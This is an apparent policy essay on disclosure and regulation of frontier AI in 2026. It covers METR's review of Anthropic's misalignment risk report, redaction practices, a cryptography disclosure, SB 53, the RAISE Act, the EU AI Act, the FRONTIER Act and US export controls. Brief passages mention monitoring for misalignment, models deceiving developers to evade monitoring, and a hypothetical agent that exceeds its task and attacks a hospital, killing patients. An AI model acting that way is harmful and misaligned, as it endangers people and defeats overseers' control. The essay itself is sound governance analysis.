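In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and the reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

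Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This kind of "low" is much less reassuring, because it depends on models having limited ability, and each new model is more capable. By the time the review came out on 20 October, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

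The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who carefully read all 186 pages would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove the examples. For instance, if they described behaviour that its monitors had missed, an attacker might have learned from them. But the company could still have published how many examples there were and how serious it thought they were. A redaction can hide details without making the findings seem more reassuring than the full evidence supports. Reviewers who have seen both versions are the right people to judge whether a redaction misleads readers in this way.

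Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are justified and whether any of them matter to a disagreement with the company. Anthropic had already asked METR for such comments on a pilot report the year before (Anthropic, 2025). But the policy requires a full external review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. For weaker models, Anthropic can choose whether to have a review, unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

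### Who controls a reviewer's findings?

A week before the misalignment review appeared, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators employee-like access the month before, but they worried that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), summarising the Reuters story, said that negotiations over editorial restrictions had lasted into October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

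Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic argued that evaluators with deep access can give evidence and reasoned conclusions to the public when the company can't publish the underlying information.

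The new terms removed the veto but kept Anthropic's right to redact non-public information. Three pieces of METR's work from autumn 2026 show how the arrangements changed.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it | METR approved the edited text |
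| Review of the misalignment claim, 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, 5 November | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Although METR had the most access in November, it could share the least of the evidence behind its conclusions with readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic freely allowed METR to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work.

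METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

A statement of this kind is enough when the missing material matters little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In November, however, readers knew that most of the best evidence was missing and had to rely on METR's judgement of it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other scientists should examine evidence like this, since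 they might interpret it differently.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In a companion paper published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers can't tell from the public evidence how close the models came.

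Dropping the veto was an improvement because a company can no longer suppress an unwelcome conclusion. But a company could still use redactions to much the same effect if nobody limits them. One remedy would be to set an expiry date for each redaction made for commercial reasons. Keeping training methods secret becomes much less valuable as competitors catch up, so publishing the evidence a year later would do a company fairly little harm and would let scientists check whether the evaluators had interpreted it correctly.

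### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They had told the US government before the announcement. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

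Anthropic had handled a related discovery differently five days earlier. It published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, including a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the American standards. Since attackers could not use the result against those standards, Anthropic lost little by publishing the mathematics, and experts could check it.

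The December weaknesses are in algorithms that people use now. Publishing the methods would give attackers a head start, because replacing cryptography across banks, phones and government networks takes far longer than writing a program to exploit a flaw. A company that finds a flaw can normally warn the product's maker and wait for a repair, but no single maker can repair an algorithm used throughout the internet.

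The companies could still advise organisations to move to the newer standards without naming the algorithms, because moving protects an organisation whichever older algorithm is weak. But the vagueness also did harm. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, as Bloomingbit (December 2026) reported in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, and people had to learn from a newspaper that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

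Outsiders also can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat. The best independent evidence comes from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that the agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid and also saw no immediate threat. The agency's assessment is much stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, though Britain is a close ally of the United States.

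Telling a government first is also risky, because the agencies best able to understand a cryptographic weakness include some whose job includes breaking codes, and they might prefer to exploit it secretly. The public announcement reduces this risk by giving everyone a reason to change their systems.

The companies were probably right to withhold the methods for now, but they can't rely on secrecy for long. Two developers found weaknesses independently, so a third developer or a foreign government may well do the same. The companies would do better to set a date for publishing the details, so that organisations know how long they have to switch.

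### Dividing up one result

Most results are easier to divide into parts to publish and parts to withhold than the cryptographic ones. Suppose an AI company tests whether an unreleased model can redesign dangerous DNA sequences so that gene-synthesis companies fail to recognise them. The model succeeds for seven of ten pathogens, up from one for the previous model. The company concludes that the new model has crossed its threshold and needs stricter filters.

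| Part of the result | Public | Accredited reviewers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion: the model crossed the threshold | Yes, by the time of release | Yes, before the release decision | Yes, as soon as the company reaches it |
| Method and score: 7 of 10, with the number of attempts, the tools and the earlier model's score | Yes, without details that identify a weak screening system | All of it, including failed runs | All of it |
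| Task content: the sequences, prompts and successful disguises | No | A sample, in a secure room, for reviewers with the right expertise | Yes, for the agency responsible for biosecurity |

The public needs to know the test method as well as the score, because seven successes with one attempt at each pathogen would suggest a far more dangerous model than seven successes with a thousand attempts at each. Publishing the score might point a terrorist towards this model, but it wouldn't explain how to disguise a sequence, and the filters should be in place by the time of release.

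Some reviewers have to see the task content because the score is only as reliable as the test. An expert might notice that four of the seven designs would never work in a living cell, or that the company used outdated screening software. The reviewers could then publish their judgement of the test without publishing any sequences. They would usually need to see only a sample of the tasks, which would limit the damage if a reviewer's notes leaked.

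The screening companies don't appear in the table, but they need more detail than the public, and they need it sooner. The developer, or the government on its behalf, should show each company how the model got past its screening system so that the company can fix the problem. Once the companies have fixed it, the developer could publish a general description of the weakness. Specific sequences should stay secret, because old or careless suppliers may never update their software.

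Most of this secrecy would achieve less for a model with published weights, because anyone could download the model and run a similar test. The company would therefore need to tell the government and the screening companies before releasing the weights.

### Telling governments before and during training

OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, so a duty to disclose at release would never have applied to it. A government that wanted to know about the model would have had to hear about it during training.

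Belfield considers what the Seoul promises on early risk assessment and sharing with trusted actors could mean in practice. Before a large training run, a company could disclose:

- when it expects training to start and finish, and how much computing power it will use
- what the training data contains, such as biological sequences
- how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model may approach a threshold
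- how it will monitor the model's abilities and risks during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- how it will protect the model from theft and sabotage
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

If companies said months ahead when they expected to finish a model, testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute could have staff ready. Police, schools and cybersecurity agencies could also prepare.

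Officials could also check a company's figures against one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a company reported a huge training run but expected only modest performance, officials would have reason to ask why. This check has become less reliable as companies use more reinforcement learning.

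Belfield expects little extra paperwork, since a company planning an expensive project already has the information. Commercial sensitivity is a bigger obstacle, because competitors could use training dates and computing power to guess a model's release date and cost. Belfield thinks companies should weigh this risk against the public benefit of disclosing each item, and leaves most of the choices open.

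A sensible division would give governments the full list, and the public the expected level of danger, the testing plan and a general statement about security. The location of the computers may be hard to keep secret, because Belfield points out that the largest clusters are increasingly easy to identify from satellite images and their power supply.

Competitors that share their plans privately with each other may break competition law. Disclosing those plans to the public, or only to a government, should not raise the same concern.

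A forecast made before training can be wrong, so companies would have to update it when test results differ from what they predicted. OpenAI did something close to this in August, when it warned that the unfinished Astra might have Critical cyber capability. The warning came almost four weeks before release, which gave defenders some time to prepare.

One good reason for companies to hesitate before telling officials so much so early is that they can't predict what a government will do with the information. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the US government would not disclose how its own reviews of new models work.

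## What do the laws in force require?

California and the European Union already regulate the release of frontier models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to assess severe risks, keep a written safety framework and report serious incidents. None requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. Congress has passed no comparable law, and Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created only a voluntary federal framework.

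The laws resemble one another because lawmakers copied from each other and from the companies' own policies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with international approaches and finds four recurring measures, including having a safety framework, publishing it and assessing risks.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties for developers began on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because this threshold is based on revenue,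 a laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training and still not face the heavier duties.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Information doesn't count if people can already find it from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a company can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones.

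SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of internal deployment. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test or threshold. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

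A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. Every report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. A limited release to customers counts as deployment, but giving evaluators access to the model does not.

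Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public doesn't see these summaries.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If they find that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured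 nobody, so it would qualify only if the agents' conduct met that last condition.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but the statute sets no fine for those that don't.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger to the authorities. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting and monthly updates on any investigation. These protections matter because the state has no inspectors inside the companies. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

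### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

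New York lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The law now covers the same models as SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and its rules on internal deployment are similar. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers must also file disclosures with the state.

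New York's law still differs from California's in two important ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, against 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office may be able to demand more detailed frameworks by regulation, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. The fines are as small as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

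### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models and companies than either state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; protect the model from theft; and report serious incidents without undue delay.

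These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

The Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The European Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

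Signatories assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They send a detailed model report by the time of release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office may accept the report up to 15 business days late if the company has acted in good faith and sent an interim version. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. European officials therefore receive much more than the public does, whereas California's law requires companies to publish the main documents.

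The code also contains a pause rule. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Each signatory sets its own criteria for "acceptable" in its framework, but the AI Office receives the framework and can question it.

The European rules are weakest on internal deployment. The code requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the market. A recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A research model that a company never intends to sell, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside the law altogether.

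Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not enforce any of this, although its AI Office had been collecting information from companies and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since then, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

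In 2026, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The package did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. It also strengthened the AI Office, which alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A developer's model and the chatbot based on it therefore now have the same supervisor.

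In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organisation Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Releasing a model known to be dangerous

The table shows whether a company may release a new model after testing reveals that the model could help someone cause a catastrophe and the company accurately reports this to everyone the law requires.

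| Law | May the company release it? | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, unless its own framework rules this out | Sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company broke its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, on the same condition | Seek a similar fine, and write more detailed rules |
| European Union, AI Act and code | Not if it has signed the code and finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria; a company that hasn't signed must still mitigate the risk | Fine the company, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

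Even in California, releasing the model could be very expensive for the company, because people harmed by it could sue under ordinary liability law. The company's own test results would be strong evidence against it.

The American laws enforce each company's own framework. Two companies might release equally dangerous models, each with a filter that stops 90% of attacks. If the first company promised in its framework to stop 99% and the second promised "reasonable" filtering, then under SB 53 the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Both would have broken a law that set an external standard, such as requiring filters to stop at least 95% of attacks.

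Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks has advantages. Legislators don't have to decide what makes a model safe, which nobody yet knows how to specify well, and a company can't quietly ignore a promise that has become inconvenient. But precise promises expose a company to penalties more than vague ones do, and a company can still change its promises. A developer could drop a pause rule, as Anthropic did in February, and California could not object as long as the developer published the new text and its reasons. Because developers have 30 days after a change to publish it, the statute even seems to let a company amend its framework, release a model that the old version would have held back, and explain the change several weeks later.

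European law falls between the two approaches. The law itself imposes the duty to mitigate systemic risk, and the Commission can enforce it against a company whose framework is too lenient. But officials will probably have to rely heavily on the company's own criteria until they have a clearer idea of how much risk is too much.

### From the end of training to a serious incident

This example uses an invented company with annual revenue of $10 billion that sells its models in California, New York and the European Union. It has signed the code of practice, published its frameworks and told the Commission about its next model before training ended on 1 March 2027. That July, a customer's agent running on the model goes far beyond its task and attacks a hospital group's computer systems. Two patients die, and the damage exceeds $1 billion.

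| Event | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: training ends and staff start using the model | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment, to the Office of Emergency Services, in the next quarterly submission | Similar summary, to the new state office | No new report; risk assessment continues |
| 5 April: tests find a dangerous cyber capability | No immediate report | No immediate report | No immediate report; the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable |
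| 1 June: general release | Public transparency report, by that day | Public transparency report, by that day | Model report to the AI Office, normally by that day |
| 10 July: the company learns of the attack and its own model's role | An appropriate authority by 11 July if lives are still in imminent danger; Office of Emergency Services by 25 July | State office by 13 July | AI Office by 12 July, because the attack disrupted critical infrastructure |
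| Afterwards | Amended report, if the company chooses | Depends on the office's rules | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The European code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

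In April, the company has its best evidence that the model is dangerous, and its staff are already using the model, but no official has a right to be told the test result that week. If the company sent California a summary at the end of March, the next would not be due until the end of June, after the release.

The penalties also differ. If the company reported the July attack late, California could seek $1 million for that violation. The Commission could fine the same company up to $300 million and order changes to the model.

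### China and Britain

China comes closest of these jurisdictions to requiring approval before release. Companies that offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment deals largely with forbidden content, much of it political. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance. Chinese developers have no general duty to publish the results of tests for catastrophic risk.

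Britain has no statute on frontier models, although its ministers have talked of legislation since 2024. Testing and disclosure there remain voluntary.

### The FRONTIER Act

In the United States, the most detailed proposal for a national law is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and it had not advanced further by September.

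The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of SB 53 and adds outside checks. It sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework; yearly audit of compliance with it; registration; regular reports on internal use |
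| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Independent assessment at least every six months |

Because the bill counts spending, it covers many well-funded laboratories that SB 53's revenue test would miss. It also drops California's condition that somebody must be hurt, so any theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over the model would be a reportable incident.

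Independent verification organisations, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would carry out the six-monthly assessments. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that developers would choose their own assessors. The assessor would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether that response is adequate. The developer would have to publish the report with redactions within 30 days of receiving it, and officials could challenge the redactions as too broad. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

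Assessors would judge companies against an external standard, which no American law now contains. Under that standard, a company's safeguards would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a strange test for a safety law, because a model expected to bring great medical advances could pass despite a risk of disaster that few people would tolerate. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of such a disaster with much confidence.

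The bill also sets no fine for falling short of the standard, although it would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an assessor, denying the assessor access or failing to file the required responses. The Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory, but as the bill is written, a company could reject every recommendation, report this honestly and keep selling the model. To stop it, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order based on an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals, and federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model on that ground.

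If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due about six months later. Companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor, who would have up to six months to report. Even if the government issued that licence on the day the rules came out, the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028.

### Should federal law override the states?

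The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set rules for their own use of AI. State attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue under the federal law.

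Supporters want developers to have one set of rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan called the bill "a single, clear national standard." The White House makes a partly constitutional argument. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it holds that states should not regulate AI development at all because AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. This argument has some merit, since a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them. But New York and California have already removed most of the conflict by aligning their laws, so complying with both is less of a burden than people who warn of a patchwork suggest.

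Opponents mostly object to what the states would lose in exchange. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it in that form. It wanted narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill would override state laws in only three areas, but with no expiry date.

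The FRONTIER Act would be stricter on the largest companies than the state laws it replaced, so the replacement looks reasonable on that measure alone, but the drafting creates problems. The override would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have a year from then to publish a federal framework. California's duty to follow a framework could therefore lapse months before the federal one began, unless courts decided that the word "new" spares laws already in force. The override would also protect every AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if better training methods let companies build dangerous models with less computing power. States could no longer fill that gap with reporting or auditing rules.

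The bill might, however, still allow states to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, which New York decided against doing. A state could argue that such a ban remains lawful because it is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Developers would certainly contest that in court.

Other members of Congress are working on alternatives. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe releases and require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. In September they had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. On 19 November, three House members from both parties announced a competing outline (Office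 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Until one of these proposals passes, SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law is due to start in January.

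## What happens when a government decides which models may be released?

No US statute requires permission to release a model, but the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 and delayed the general release of one of OpenAI's. Officials used an executive order, export law and private requests, which gave the companies very different rights to refuse.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? |
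|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Cancelled the signing of an order with reviews of up to 90 days | None, because the order never took effect | There was nothing to refuse |
| 2 June | Ordered agencies to design reviews of up to 30 days | Executive order | Yes |
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign person's use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Export control letter | No, but it could apply for a licence or sue |
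| 26 June | Had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 | A request | Yes, in law |
| Early August | Finished the review framework | The June executive order | Yes |

### From 90 days to 30

The White House began work on an order about AI and cybersecurity after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April. A May draft would have let officials examine a model for up to 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign the order in front of AI executives, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly raised the concern that a voluntary review would turn into licensing and give China the lead.

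Twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set a maximum of 30 days. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Like the leaked May draft, the section states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

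A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies, so developers could decline every part of the review. In *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's advice to developers, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) warned that a company that declined could face criticism if its model later harmed national security. They advised companies that took part to insist on protection for their secrets.

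The 30-day limit applies only to the period before a model's release to trusted partners. The order sets no deadline for the general release that follows, or for deciding whether a model is covered. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

### How export law took two models off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

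Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

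Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but government testers could easily check it. Unless officials had evidence they have not disclosed, withdrawing the models looks out of proportion to the danger.

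The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

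Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds given in the letter. The first is a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. This second ground does not easily explain why the ban also covered Canadians.

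A harder problem is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Handing over model weights would probably qualify. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

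The best counterargument is that someone can extract some of a model's ability by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and suggested that dangerous answers might themselves be controlled technology. However, he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which targeted the models rather than particular answers.

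No court settled whether the controls were lawful before they ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Challengers have few other arguments, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law people normally use to contest federal agencies' decisions in court.

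Commerce allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. According to DW, the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

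### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic received its letter. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch.

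No published order required OpenAI to wait. If it had refused, officials would have needed legal power to stop it, and the power they had just used on Anthropic could be challenged in court. But a lawsuit might have taken months, while a letter like the one Anthropic received could have shut the model down within hours. OpenAI agreed to wait and lost 12 days, while Anthropic, which had refused, according to Sacks, lost its newest models for 18 days.

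### The unpublished framework

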